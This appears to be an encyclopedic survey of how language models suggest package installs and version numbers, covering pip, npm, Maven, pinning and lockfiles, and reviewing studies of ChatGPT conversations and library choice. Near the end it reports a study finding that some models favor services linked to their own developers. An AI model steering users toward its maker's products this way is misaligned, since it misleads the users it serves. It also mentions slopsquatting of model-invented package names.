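# Package installs recommended by language models: how often assistants suggest dependencies and which versions they give

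## Packages, install commands and version numbers

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, can write code, which often relies on software that other people have written. The answer may then include a command to fetch that software, such as `pip install pandas` for a Python program that works with tables of data. Such a command is an install suggestion, meaning an explicit instruction to install a named package. This one doesn't specify a release of pandas, so the code in the same answer may not run on the release the user gets. Researchers have measured how often models make install suggestions and how good the package names and version numbers in them are, but they have used similar terms for rather different counts, so this section defines the terms first.

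### Registries and names

A package is reusable code published under a name in a public registry. Python's main registry is PyPI, JavaScript's is npm and Java's is Maven Central. As of September 2024, npm was the largest registry, with more than 3 million packages and 25 million releases (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025, *Pinning Is Futile*). Anyone can claim an unused name on PyPI or npm, which makes it possible to register names that models tend to invent, a practice called slopsquatting.

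A package manager is a program that downloads packages from a registry and puts them where code can load them. Python's standard package manager is pip. JavaScript's is npm, which is also the name of its registry. Many Java projects use Maven, which also compiles and tests the project.

A package's name in the registry (its package name) can differ from the name used to load it in code (its import name). A Python program loads the machine-learning library scikit-learn with `import sklearn` and the image library Pillow with `import PIL`, so copying the import name into an install command doesn't work reliably. In Java, according to Apache Maven's *POM Reference*, a package's address consists of a groupId (roughly, the publisher), an artifactId (the package itself) and a version, and the groupId need not match the structure of the code inside. In JavaScript the two names normally agree, although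 a project can rename a package for its own use. For example, `npm install jquery2@npm:jquery@2` makes version 2 of jQuery available as jquery2.

A dependency is a package that a program needs in order to run or to build. Direct dependencies are the ones the program uses itself, and transitive dependencies are the ones that other dependencies need. Most dependencies are usually transitive. In a sample of 10,000 JavaScript and TypeScript projects on GitHub, He and colleagues found a median of 11 direct and 150 transitive dependencies, counting only what the finished program needs. Installing one package that a model suggests can therefore bring in many others that do not appear in the model's answer.

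### Version numbers, constraints and the files that hold them

Package authors publish changes as releases, each with its own version number. Many follow *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* (SemVer), a specification originally written by Tom Preston-Werner, a cofounder of GitHub. Its version numbers have three parts, major.minor.patch. An author raises the patch number for a bug fix, the minor number for new functionality that leaves existing code working, and the major number for a change that can break existing code. Each part is a separate whole number, so 1.10.0 comes after 1.9.0.

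While the major version is zero, anything may change at any time, so 0.5.0 is not guaranteed to be compatible with 0.4.0. The specification also forbids changing a release once it is published, so even a small correction needs a new version number. Without that rule, the same number could refer to different code on different days. These rules are only a convention, and He and colleagues cite several studies of packages that break them. Apache Maven uses version numbers only to order releases, and an increase in the first number has no special meaning there.

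A version constraint limits which releases the package manager may install. A pin allows exactly one release, and a range allows several. In npm's notation, `7.5.4` is a pin, `~1.21.0` allows 1.21.0 and later 1.21 patches, and `^8.3.5` allows any release from 8.3.5 up to, but not including, 9.0.0. In pip's notation, `pandas==2.2.0` is a pin and `pandas>=2.2.0` sets a minimum. The bare `pip install pandas` is an unpinned suggestion, meaning it has no constraint and the package manager picks the release at installation. A minimum version is a constraint but not a pin, so anyone who counts "commands with a version" has to decide whether to include minimum versions.

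Projects keep this information in files. The manifest, such as requirements.txt in many Python projects, package.json for npm or pom.xml for Maven, lists the direct dependencies and any constraints the developers chose. A lockfile, which the package manager generates, records the exact version selected for every direct and transitive dependency. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared seven package managers and found that all except Gradle, a Java tool, generate a lockfile by default. The other six also store checksums in the lockfile or a companion file, so they can detect downloads whose contents have changed.

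That default seems to matter a great deal. Among 4,859 fairly mature GitHub projects, 81.4% had a lockfile in their shared code as of March 2025. The share was 99.7% for Go projects and 0.9% (three out of 323) for Gradle projects.

### What one request does in pip, npm and Maven

Suppose that a user has a working project and a model suggests one more package, without a version.

With `pip install pandas`, pip reads the request, works out which releases to install for pandas and for everything pandas needs, builds whatever needs building, and installs the lot. The rule in pip's documentation is to choose the latest version that meets the constraints. With no constraint, that means the newest release, subject to some qualifications:

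- Pre-releases, the test versions that authors publish ahead of a finished one, do not count unless the request names one or, as pip's *user guide* adds, the package has no stable release.
- Authors can mark a release as unsuitable for some versions of Python, and pip then passes over it. Someone on an old Python may get an old pandas from the very command that gives a colleague the newest.
- If pandas is already on the machine, pip leaves the installed version alone unless the user adds `--upgrade`.

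Running `pip install` does not change any file in the project. pip reads a requirements.txt when a user points to it, but `pip install` does not write one. A user who wants a record has to ask for it, for instance with the `--report` option. Six months later, the same command may install a different release on a fresh machine, and the project will have no record of which release the code first ran with.

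The npm command looks the same but does more. For `npm install sax`, the example in npm's documentation, npm looks up the release tagged "latest", a label that the package's publisher controls and that usually marks the newest stable release. If that release does not support the user's version of Node.js (the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser), npm installs the newest one that does. It then writes the package's name and a version range to the manifest, package.json, and the exact version to the lockfile, package-lock.json.

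If the tag points to 8.3.5, the manifest will contain `^8.3.5` and the lockfile 8.3.5. A colleague who later runs `npm install` with no package name also gets 8.3.5, if that version still fits the range in the manifest. Without the lockfile, the same command could install 8.9.0. If the two files conflict, `npm install` follows the manifest and updates the lockfile, while `npm ci` stops with an error. A user can pin the exact version in the manifest from the start by adding `--save-exact` to the install command.

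With Maven, unlike the other tools, a developer normally adds a dependency by editing pom.xml. Apache Maven's *Maven Getting Started Guide* lists four fields for each dependency, which are a groupId, an artifactId, a version and a scope, meaning the part of the build that uses the package. (The scope has a default, so many real entries omit it.) In the guide's example, the developer adds the logging library log4j by finding its list of releases on Maven Central and copying the newest version number, 1.2.12, into pom.xml. Maven downloads that version at the next compilation. The guide still gives 1.2.12 as the latest version, although the Log4j project retired the whole 1.x line in 2015. Any version number in a written guide becomes outdated this way as the registry adds newer releases.

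A Maven dependency entry with no version normally fails. Apache Maven's *Improve the message when the version is missing from a dependency*, a report in the project's issue tracker, shows the error: `'dependencies.dependency.version' is missing`. The usual exception is a project that sets its versions centrally, in a section called dependencyManagement or in the file of a parent project. Apache Maven's *Introduction to the Dependency Mechanism* explains that individual entries may then omit the version.

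Maven treats a plain version number in pom.xml, such as `1.0`, as a "soft requirement", which a different version elsewhere in the dependency tree can override. A strict pin needs brackets, as in `[1.0]`. When soft requirements conflict, Maven uses the version declared closest to the project in the tree, so a plain number usually holds for a package that the project lists itself but is much less certain for a transitive dependency.

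The command `mvn install` resembles `npm install` but does a different job. Apache Maven's *Introduction to the Build Lifecycle* describes "install" as a late phase of a build. Running the command compiles, tests and packages the local project, then copies the result into a repository on the user's own machine, where other local projects can use it. It also downloads the dependencies already listed in pom.xml but adds none, so a model that answers "run `mvn install`" has not suggested a package. A model that does suggest a package for Maven almost has to give a version number, because the format requires one. Any comparison of how often models state versions in Python, JavaScript and Java will partly measure this difference between the tools.

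### Five properties of a suggestion

People who call a suggested package "correct" may mean any of five things: the package exists in the registry, it is the one the user needs, the suggestion states a version, the resulting version is recent, or that version works with the code. Recency is measured against a fixed date, such as today or the model's knowledge cutoff (the date after which its training data contains little or nothing).

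An imaginary example in SemVer's specification helps to distinguish these. A program called Firetruck uses a package called Ladder and needs functionality that first appeared in Ladder 3.1.0. Suppose further that 3.1.0 is now three years old and that the newest release, 4.0.0, has dropped that functionality. The other packages below are also imaginary.

| Suggestion for Firetruck | Exists | Intended | Version stated | Recent | Works |
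|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ladders`, unrelated and abandoned | yes | no | no | no | no |
| `laddr`, unrelated, new release last week | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| `ladder-kit==2.0.0`, which nobody has published | no | no | yes | no | no |
| `ladder-copy`, a stranger's old copy of Ladder 3.1.0 | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| `ladder`, on a machine where pip finds 3.0.0 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
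| `ladder`, on a fresh machine, which gets 4.0.0 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| `ladder==3.1.0` | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

A package must exist before it can be the right one or run, but a model can give a version number even for a package that does not exist. It can also give a version that never existed for a package that does. With npm, this second mistake is at least visible, since the documentation states that requesting an unpublished version produces an error.

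In the last two rows, the three-year-old pin works, while the bare name fetches the newest release and fails. A study that scores suggestions by recency will therefore rank these two in the opposite order from a study that runs the code, and neither ranking is wrong. In the two rows for plain `ladder`, the same suggestion installed different releases on different machines. The recency and compatibility of an unpinned suggestion thus depend on the user's computer and the date as well as on the model's answer.

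### What a pin buys and what it costs

Pinning makes installs repeatable. A project gets the same release next month and on a colleague's machine, so a breaking change in a new release cannot stop a program that nobody has touched. Pinning also keeps out malicious updates to the package, but it keeps out bug fixes and security patches too, until somebody changes the version number. A project can go on using a pinned release long after its flaws have been listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVEs).

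He and colleagues tried to measure this for npm. They took 20,000 projects, half of them published packages and half other GitHub projects, and copied each manifest without the carets and tildes, which pinned each of those ranges to the lowest version it had allowed. Then they had npm resolve both versions of each manifest as of five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. Averaged over projects and dates, pinning raised the number of outdated direct dependencies from 5.96 to 8.78 and the number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities from 2.13 to 2.70. It lowered the number of automatic updates from 30.30 to 24.86. The simulation assumes that nobody changes a pin all year, so these figures show the effect of pinning and then neglecting the pins. A team that updates its pins regularly would have fewer outdated packages but more work.

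Pinning direct dependencies gave limited protection. The average number of version ranges among all of a project's dependencies, direct and transitive, fell only about 1%, from 432.35 to 427.83, because transitive dependencies keep their own ranges. In projects with 498 or more dependencies, the estimated exposure to malicious updates rose, which the paper attributes to how npm resolves dependencies. These results cover only npm and may not apply to Maven, where pinning is common and conflicts are handled differently.

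Practitioners disagree about whether to pin dependencies or allow version ranges, partly because they worry about different things. He and colleagues cite two surveys. In one from 2020, most npm developers favoured ranges, mainly for easier maintenance. The other asked 17 experts and 134 developers about attacks through dependencies, and pinning ranked among the three best safeguards for its cost.

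Advice also depends on what the user is building. An application is a program that people run and that no other package depends on. Its developers can keep version ranges in the manifest and commit a lockfile, which fixes the versions of both direct and transitive dependencies. Builds then repeat exactly until the developers choose to regenerate the lockfile to move to newer releases.

This arrangement fails for a published library because programs that use the library receive only the constraints in its manifest, not its lockfile. A pin in the manifest therefore applies to every program downstream. Two libraries that pin different releases of the same third package cannot share a Python environment, which holds one version of each package. npm can install both releases side by side, but this duplicates the package. SemVer uses the term "version lock" for constraints so tight that upgrading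 one package requires new releases of everything that depends on it. In SemVer's example, Firetruck should therefore accept Ladder releases from 3.1.0 up to but not including 4.0.0, a range that admits later fixes and excludes the release that would break the program.

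## Install suggestions and version numbers in real ChatGPT conversations

The most direct evidence on how often an assistant tells people to install packages in everyday use is from 2023. In *The role of library versions in Developer-ChatGPT conversations*, Raj and Costa (2024) searched conversations that developers had held with ChatGPT and shared publicly. Among conversations whose code imported a library (their word for a package), 27% contained an install command. Of those, 18% contained a version number anywhere in the conversation. Raj and Costa presented this preliminary study as a five-minute talk in the Mining Challenge at MSR 2024, a software engineering conference. Nobody appears to have repeated the count on later conversations.

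### Where the conversations came from

In late May 2023, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users publish a conversation as a web link. For *DevGPT*, Xiao, Treude and colleagues (2023) collected these links nine times between July and October 2023 from GitHub, where developers store and discuss code, and from the forum Hacker News. The dataset, also called DevGPT, contains 29,778 prompts with their answers.

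Raj and Costa kept 4,116 ChatGPT conversations linked from four places: code files, commits (saved changes to a project), issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed changes). Code files supplied 2,540 of them. They left out links from Hacker News and GitHub's discussion boards because people there were not directly applying ChatGPT's advice to a particular project.

The 4,116 figure counts links. It equals the sum of the working links that Xiao and colleagues list for those four places, and developers sometimes posted the same conversation in more than one place. In the whole dataset, 4,733 links led to only 3,794 distinct conversations. Raj and Costa don't describe removing repeats, so some conversations may be counted twice in the results below. *Do Prompt Patterns Affect Code Quality?* (2025), a later study using DevGPT, removed duplicates and conversations unrelated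 to software.

### From 4,116 conversations to 131

The filter had four steps:

1. Of the 4,116 conversations, 2,397 (58%) contained a code snippet.
2. Of those, 973 had a snippet in Java, Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript.
3. Of the 973, half (486) had a snippet with the keyword `import` or, in JavaScript, `require`. These keywords load code from elsewhere.
4. Of the 486, 131 contained an install command. The search terms included `pip install`, `conda install` (conda is another package manager used with Python), `npm install` and `mvn install`.

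The 131 conversations are 27% of those that import something and 13% of those with code in the four languages. The 13% is probably an underestimate, because the search for install commands covered only the 486 conversations with imports. If a user asked how to install a package and got no code that imported it, the conversation would have dropped out at step 3. If the answer contained only terminal commands, the conversation would have dropped out at step 2, because DevGPT labels such snippets as Bash, which is not one of the four languages. Bash was the third most common language in the dataset, with 4,332 snippets.

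The 27% figure could be too high or too low. `import` also loads built-in modules, such as Python's `os`, and other files in the same project. Raj and Costa mention no general step to exclude these, although they dropped five conversations without external dependencies when they read conversations manually. Code that needs nothing from a registry rarely comes with an install command, so including it lowers the share.

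Some of the matches are not install suggestions. `npm install` without a package name only installs what the manifest already lists. `mvn install` adds no dependency, so it is a poor marker of install suggestions for Java. The search would also miss dependencies that ChatGPT suggested as entries for pom.xml, and it doesn't seem to have separated commands that ChatGPT wrote from commands that users pasted into their prompts.

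These are also shares of conversations, not of answers. Conversations linked from the four places average about seven prompts each, and those linked in code files about nine. A nine-answer conversation counts once whether one answer contains an install command or all nine do. The chance that a single answer contained an install command must therefore have been lower than 27% for many of these users, but the published counts don't show how much lower.

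### How often a version appeared

Raj and Costa looked for versions by searching both prompts and answers, including the code, for numbers in the three-part format of semantic versioning. They read the matches and removed false ones, such as IP addresses. A version appeared in 47 of the 486 conversations (9.7%) and in 24 of the 131 with an install command (18.3%).

They describe these two rates as similar and find that surprising, since one might expect versions to come up more when someone is about to install something. But the 486 conversations include the 131 with an install command, which hides part of the difference. Of the other 355, 23 (6.5%) mention a version, so versions were nearly three times as common in conversations with an install command as in the rest.

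| Where the developer shared the link | Conversations that import a library | With an install command | Version mentioned, install command present | Version mentioned, no install command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code files | 286 | 86 (30%) | 10 of 86 (12%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Issues | 107 | 23 (21%) | 7 of 23 (30%) | 1 of 84 (1%) |
| Pull requests | 53 | 15 (28%) | 4 of 15 (27%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
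| Commits | 40 | 7 (18%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | 8 of 33 (24%) |
| All | 486 | 131 (27%) | 24 of 131 (18%) | 23 of 355 (6.5%) |

The difference goes the same way in all four places, though some of these groups are tiny. With so few conversations, the 18% has a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 26%. The interval for the 6.5% is about 4% to 10%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. (Both intervals treat the conversations as independent, and the repeated links make them somewhat too narrow.)

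Finding install commands and version numbers in the same conversations doesn't show that ChatGPT tended to add versions to its commands. Long conversations have more room for both. Troubleshooting also produces both, as users paste error messages full of version numbers and ChatGPT suggests something new to install. The figures for issues, where developers often discuss things that broke, would fit that explanation.

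The 18% also includes conversations that mention a version number without an install command that specifies one, so it isn't the share of install commands that specified a release. For example, a conversation counts if the user pastes an error message containing "pandas 2.2.0" and ChatGPT answers with `pip install pandas`. It also counts if the version belongs to another package.

The search also missed some versions. A pattern for three-part numbers does not match `pandas==2.2` or "React 18", and Raj and Costa note that it would also miss "4.x.x", so they regard their counts as a lower bound on mentions. As an estimate of how often ChatGPT pinned a package, 18% could be too low or too high, but too high seems much more likely because users, rather than ChatGPT, often brought up the versions.

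### Who brought the version up

Raj and Costa read and discussed all 47 conversations that mentioned a version number. In 39 of them, the user supplied the version, either in the first prompt or in reply to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT used it in later answers. In the other eight, ChatGPT gave the version unprompted. In one of these, it gave the version of a testing library while explaining how to set up tests.

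Even if all eight of those conversations also had an install command, ChatGPT would have given a version unprompted in only 6% of the 131. In at least 16 of the 24 conversations with both an install command and a version, the user supplied the version. The 6% is an upper limit only for versions that the search could detect, but it is a better guide than the 18% to how often ChatGPT gives versions unprompted.

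The published figures in *The role of library versions in developer-ChatGPT conversations* have small inconsistencies. The text reports 129 conversations with an install command, but the tables report 131, which is also the sum of the counts for the four places. In the text, ChatGPT raises the version in ten conversations, which together with the users' 39 would make 49, not 47. The table and the paper's slides, which have the same title, both give eight. The introduction states that 88.5% of the 486 conversations mention no version, but 47 out of 486 leaves 90.3%. None of this changes the overall result.

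Users gave versions for several reasons. In 13 conversations they shared their project's configuration, often by pasting a whole manifest. For example, one developer who wanted help refactoring an old React app included its package.json along with the source code. In eight conversations the version was part of the code. One of those users had an error in a program that specified a version of jQuery. ChatGPT explained which feature was missing and proposed a different library, but did not solve the problem.

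Ten conversations were about incompatible packages or versions, and ChatGPT's own answers had caused the conflict in nine of them. In one long exchange, the developer repeatedly pasted in error logs and ChatGPT proposed fixes. Raj and Costa report that such attempts had mixed results.

ChatGPT caused nine of the ten conflicts, but that is not a failure rate. The search for conflicts covered only conversations that mentioned a version, and a user whose code broke could have complained without mentioning one. Others will have fixed the problem themselves or given up without reporting it in the chat. The nine cases do show that advice without versions could lead to conflicts that users then had to bring back to ChatGPT.

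### Whether a bare name recommends the latest release

When a package manager is given a name without a version, it normally picks the newest release that suits the machine. Raj and Costa conclude from the missing versions that ChatGPT "implicitly recommends the latest library version", which is roughly right about what happens on the user's machine. But the conclusion is easily misread as one about ChatGPT, when the package manager chose the release.

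A model can write `pip install pandas` without any information about which release is newest. For example, a model whose training data ended before pandas 2.0 came out in April 2023 might put that command above code that uses `DataFrame.append`, which pandas 2.0 removed. On a fresh machine, the command would install the new pandas and the code would fail. It would be odd to call this a preference for the latest version, since the code assumes an older one. In the 355 conversations that had imports but no install command, there is no command to interpret, and the user may already have had some release of the package installed.

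Conversations in which users asked for the latest version are a better test, but there are very few of them. O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for them in WildChat, a public collection of chats with a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. The chatbot had no web access, so it could not look up releases. The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 conversations involving Python, then checked the candidates by hand and found six in which the user asked for code using the latest version of a library, as if the model's knowledge were current.

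In three of the six conversations, the model warned that its training data had a cutoff date and then answered. In the other three it gave no warning, and two of those users seem to have had trouble with the code. One eventually worked out that the code was written for an outdated version of Pyrogram, a library for Telegram, and sent the model a link to the official documentation. These conversations show that a request for the latest version could produce code for an old one, but six are too few to establish a rate, and the screening step may have missed others.

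O'Brien and colleagues excluded users who only wanted the command for installing the newest release. Such a request is about how to use pip, and a correct answer doesn't require any version numbers. The same distinction applies to coding agents, which are models that edit projects and run commands themselves. According to *YUL* (2026), agents that wrote version numbers from memory often specified outdated releases, while their package-manager commands mostly fetched current ones.

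An unpinned suggestion is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned. To find that out, researchers have to get the model to output a version number, as *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) does with tasks from Stack Overflow questions.

### Later collections of conversations

DevGPT contains only conversations that developers chose to post, so it may not be representative even of 2023. Developers may have posted them to credit ChatGPT for some code or to show colleagues what they had tried, and they presumably kept many failed or trivial ones private. Two-thirds of the conversations with an install command came from links in code files. The data don't show whether private conversations had more or fewer install commands. The models have also changed a great deal since then, so the counts are best treated as a historical record.

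WildChat would be the obvious source for a newer count. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (Zhong, Zou and Adams, 2025), a study from Queen's University in Canada, collected every WildChat conversation in which the model produced labelled code. The first version covered 82,845 conversations, according to LeadDev's *AI coding assistants are twice as verbose as Stack Overflow* (2025). The current version has 587,568, dating from April 2023 to July 2025, more than 140 times the number Raj and Costa started with.

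Zhong and colleagues sorted these conversations by topic and ran automatic checks on the code, but they didn't count install commands or version numbers. Their quality checks also skipped Bash, the third most common language in the dataset at 16%, where many of the install commands would be. The closest result is that the checking tool Pylint reported an import error in 20.8% of the Python snippets from first answers. Pylint gives this error when it can't find a module on the machine that runs the check, so the figure depends on what the researchers had installed and doesn't show whether ChatGPT had told the user to install anything.

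Repeating the count on the Queen's University dataset would not give a figure directly comparable with the one from DevGPT. In the Queen's University data, 81% of conversations consist of one prompt and one answer, and the average is about two exchanges, against roughly seven in DevGPT. Shorter conversations would probably lower the share that contain an install command, even if ChatGPT's behavior had not changed. Counting install commands per answer would avoid this problem.

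Other studies of real conversations cover related topics but don't measure install suggestions. Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode Revisited*, checked whether the modules that ChatGPT imported in WildChat exist, so their results cover import names, not install commands. *Why Do Developers Engage with ChatGPT in Issue-Tracker?* (2024) sorted conversations linked in GitHub issues by topic and put 7.38% under configuration management, which includes problems with installing packages but also repository access and permissions. *Unveiling the Role of ChatGPT in Software Development* (2025) built a newer set of ChatGPT links from GitHub and used it to study why developers turn to ChatGPT and what they do with the answers.

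Logs from newer tools have the same gap. *Programming by Chat* (2026) gathered 11,579 sessions with assistants that work inside a code editor, such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but analysed only the users' messages. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) published nearly 18,000 sessions with coding agents, including the commands that the agents ran. Its breakdown of those commands groups npm and uv, a package manager for Python, with tools that build and run programs, so it gives no separate figure for installs.

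Existing methods would be enough for a new count. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which studies invented package names, extracts `pip install` and `npm install` commands from models' answers to test prompts and keeps the package name from each. The same approach would work on chat logs. Recording any version constraint along with the name would show what share of install commands in real answers specify a release, which the 2023 data cannot show.

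## How often generated code relies on a third-party package

Code that imports a package relies on it, whether or not the answer tells the user to install it. About three-quarters of the 2023 ChatGPT conversations whose code imported something contained no install command, though some of that code surely needed a package. If the package is missing, the program stops with an error that gives the import name, and the user has to guess the package name from that.

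Researchers measure reliance by reading import statements and separating third-party packages from Python's standard library. This method misses code that uses a package without importing it, which can be a common mistake. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) examined 100 files that models had written for fast-changing AI frameworks such as LangChain and found that 54 lacked at least one import they needed.

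### ChatGPT and human answers to the same questions

In the largest early count, *Is ChatGPT a Good Software Librarian?*, Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 10,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They compared the imports in its code with those in the accepted human answers.

| Imports | ChatGPT | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
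| Third-party | 5,377 (48.3%) | 5,891 (38.7%) |
| Standard library | 5,029 (45.2%) | 7,538 (49.6%) |
| Neither | 730 (6.5%) | 1,778 (11.7%) |
| Total | 11,136 | 15,207 |

ChatGPT imported third-party packages 9% less often than the human authors did. These packages still made up a larger share of its imports, by 9.6 percentage points, because it imported a third fewer standard modules. The paper's summary, that ChatGPT uses third-party libraries nearly 10% more often than people do, is true only of that share. The table gives no reason to think that ChatGPT's answers required more installs.

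Every sampled question had an accepted answer containing an import, so the results don't show how often an ordinary Python question leads to a package. They also can't show how often ChatGPT gives install advice, because it was told to write only code, with no explanations.

### Six models in 2025

Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, repeated the exercise with 112 Python questions and six models: GPT-4 Turbo, o1-preview, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 Coder and WizardLM-2. Each model got only the title and text of the question, so it could explain its code and mention installation.

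They report that 54% of imports were third-party, 41% were standard and 5% matched neither group. These are shares of the 87 distinct libraries across all the answers, so a library imported in 50 answers counts only once. Counting each library once can change the result substantially. In the 2024 data, third-party packages made up 57.2% of ChatGPT's distinct libraries but only 48.3% of its imports. The 54% is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that a given import, let alone a given answer, needs an install.

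The models look similar in how much they rely on third-party packages. The third-party share of the distinct libraries each model used ranged from 51.9% for Llama 3.1 to 58.6% for Qwen 2.5 Coder. Each model used only 46 to 64 distinct libraries, so the difference is about four libraries.

Some questions also affect the 54% by naming a library, which leaves the model little choice; one asks about NumPy's power function. The figure also depends on automatic sorting, which counted any name as third-party if it was outside the standard library and existed on PyPI. The sorting therefore counted `myapp`, which the models had used as a placeholder for the user's own program, because a test package on PyPI has that name.

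The packages were mostly old and well known, with a median age of almost eight years and a median of 6,962 GitHub stars (a star is roughly a bookmark). The median number of dependencies was one. Of 181 licence records, counted separately for each model, 91% were for permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse. Latendresse and colleagues single out one exception, certifi, which DeepSeek V3 imported. They class its licence as copyleft, meaning that anyone who distributes a modified version must share it on the same terms.

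Old questions may bring up old packages, so it helps that the 2024 study compared ChatGPT's code with human answers to the same questions. The median package had 430 stars in ChatGPT's code and 23.5 in the human code, which suggests that ChatGPT tended to use more popular packages. There is weaker evidence that it used older ones, because its median package was almost three years older but the mean ages were practically equal, at 117 months. The share of packages with copyleft licences was almost the same, at 14.2% in ChatGPT's code and 13.9% in the human code.

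### Missing install instructions

Four of the 87 libraries (4.6%) matched neither the standard library nor a package on PyPI, but all four were real. Three were import names that differ from the package name: `cv2` (opencv-python), `dateutil` (python-dateutil) and `yaml` (PyYAML). The fourth, `client`, was a module inside the emailage package.

The true number of mismatched names is higher. `sklearn`, the import name of scikit-learn, passed the check because PyPI has a deprecated package called sklearn.

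An install command helps most when a package's import name differs from its install name, but the models seldom gave one in these cases. Latendresse and colleagues read the 24 answers that used `cv2`, `dateutil` or `yaml` and found an installation step in five. With the other 19, users would have to find out for themselves that, for instance, `import cv2` requires `pip install opencv-python`.

The abstract states that only two of the six models gave installation guidance, but the body of the paper names three (DeepSeek V3, GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen 2.5 Coder). Either way, the count comes from those 24 answers, so it doesn't show that the other models never give install commands. Five out of 24 is 21%, but with so few answers the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 40%.

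### NumPy and the reference solutions

If a question doesn't name a library, the model's preferences matter more. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek on 525 tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of Python exercises with reference solutions. The study excluded tasks whose description named an external library used in the reference solution, and collected three answers per model for each remaining task.

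The three libraries that all eight models used most were NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. No model used more than 39 different libraries over the 525 tasks, but the tasks may not have called for many more, since the reference solutions used only 34.

Where the models used these packages is the better evidence of a preference. The shares below are calculated from the counts that Twist and colleagues give for each model.

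| Library | Tasks with the library in the reference solution | Of the tasks where a model used it, share without it in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| NumPy | 220 | 35–45% |
| pandas | 232 | 19–24% |
| Matplotlib | 216 | 18–23% |
| scikit-learn | 98 | 4–8% |

According to the paper's abstract, NumPy use was "not required" in up to 45% of cases (48% in an earlier version), counting only tasks where the model used NumPy at least once in three attempts. The paper also reports that NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution doesn't use it. That figure pools all eight models, so a task counted if any of its 24 answers imported NumPy. For individual models, the number ranged from 76 to 165.

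"Not required" here means only that the reference solution did not use NumPy, which is weak evidence that the import was unnecessary. Another competent programmer might reasonably have used NumPy for the same task. The import also may not add anything to install, since pandas depends on NumPy and a program that uses pandas already has it. A task can also be wrongly counted as requiring NumPy, because the reference solution may use it for something the standard library does well.

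The prompt is another complication, because it required the models to "import and use at least one external library". Twist and colleagues tried three other wordings on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 Coder. Making the external library optional, or not mentioning it, did not substantially reduce use of the common packages, and sometimes increased it. Only an instruction to use the standard library "unless strictly necessary" clearly reduced their use.

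So the preference for NumPy wasn't just an effect of the prompt, and the models could often avoid external packages when told to. It is still unknown whether the code was as good without them. To find out how many imports were unnecessary, one could run both sets of answers through the benchmark's tests and count the tasks that pass in both.

A stricter definition counts only imports that the code never uses. Majdoub and colleagues found 11 of these in nine of their 100 files. This is a lower bound on unnecessary reliance, because a program can also use a package for something trivial.

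### Recommended packages and used packages

Twist and colleagues also asked each model to write the initial code for five kinds of project, 100 times each, and separately to rank the best libraries for the same projects. They compared the libraries used in the code with the models' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was statistically significant in nine of the 40 combinations of model and project, and they conclude that a model's recommendations are a weak signal of which libraries it will use.

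For packages, that conclusion seems too strong. In the database project, all eight models ranked SQLAlchemy first and used it in at least 99% of their answers. The correlation still wasn't significant for any of them, because there is almost nothing to rank when a model uses one library nearly every time. For the web server, seven of the eight models used their first recommendation most often. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended FastAPI first but mostly used Flask. The mismatch is much clearer for programming languages, where the models' usual choice differed from their first recommendation in 33 of 40 cases.

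In the project code, the models also rarely used newer packages. Across the models, Flask (2010) appeared in 88% of the web servers and FastAPI (2018) in 9%, although FastAPI was gaining GitHub stars almost three times as fast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, using FastAPI in 48% of its answers and Flask in 39%. On the benchmark tasks, no model ever used Polars, a newer alternative to pandas. These gaps show that the models lagged behind developers' interest, but they don't show that the models chose badly, because stars measure attention rather than quality.

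### Newer models

All the models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates may not hold for current models. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.4, on 20 kinds of Python task. Each kind needs an outside service, such as message queues or speech recognition, and several companies offer comparable versions of it. The choice of service largely decides which package the code imports, and the results suggest that package choice can depend on more than popularity.

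Ten of the models came from companies with a stake in one of the services, and three had no known tie to any. Six of the ten chose services linked to their developer significantly more often than the three independent models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. A service's general popularity should affect both groups, so it doesn't easily explain the difference.

### When a package is worth having

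Relying on popular packages has advantages, because many people have already run into their bugs and a model's training data probably includes many examples of their use. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) found that the quality of six models' code could differ significantly between libraries with similar functions. A user who wants working code today may do best with a library the model uses well, even if a newer one is better designed.

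*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which models succeed more often with popular frameworks, developers therefore adopt them, and the resulting code and discussion become training data for the next models. People who write new packages then struggle to get them noticed. The loop is plausible, but it depends on developers accepting the frameworks that models choose, which tests of the models alone can't establish.

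Each package gives a project more to update and more people to trust. To measure this, Ding and Stevens (2026), in *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, used language models to help write 44 small modules that need only Python's standard library. Of these, 39 had third-party counterparts, which together brought in 88 packages maintained by 128 PyPI accounts. Anyone who took over one of those accounts could put malicious code into the next release. But none of the packages had a known vulnerability at the version tested, so the benefit of removing them is avoiding future problems.

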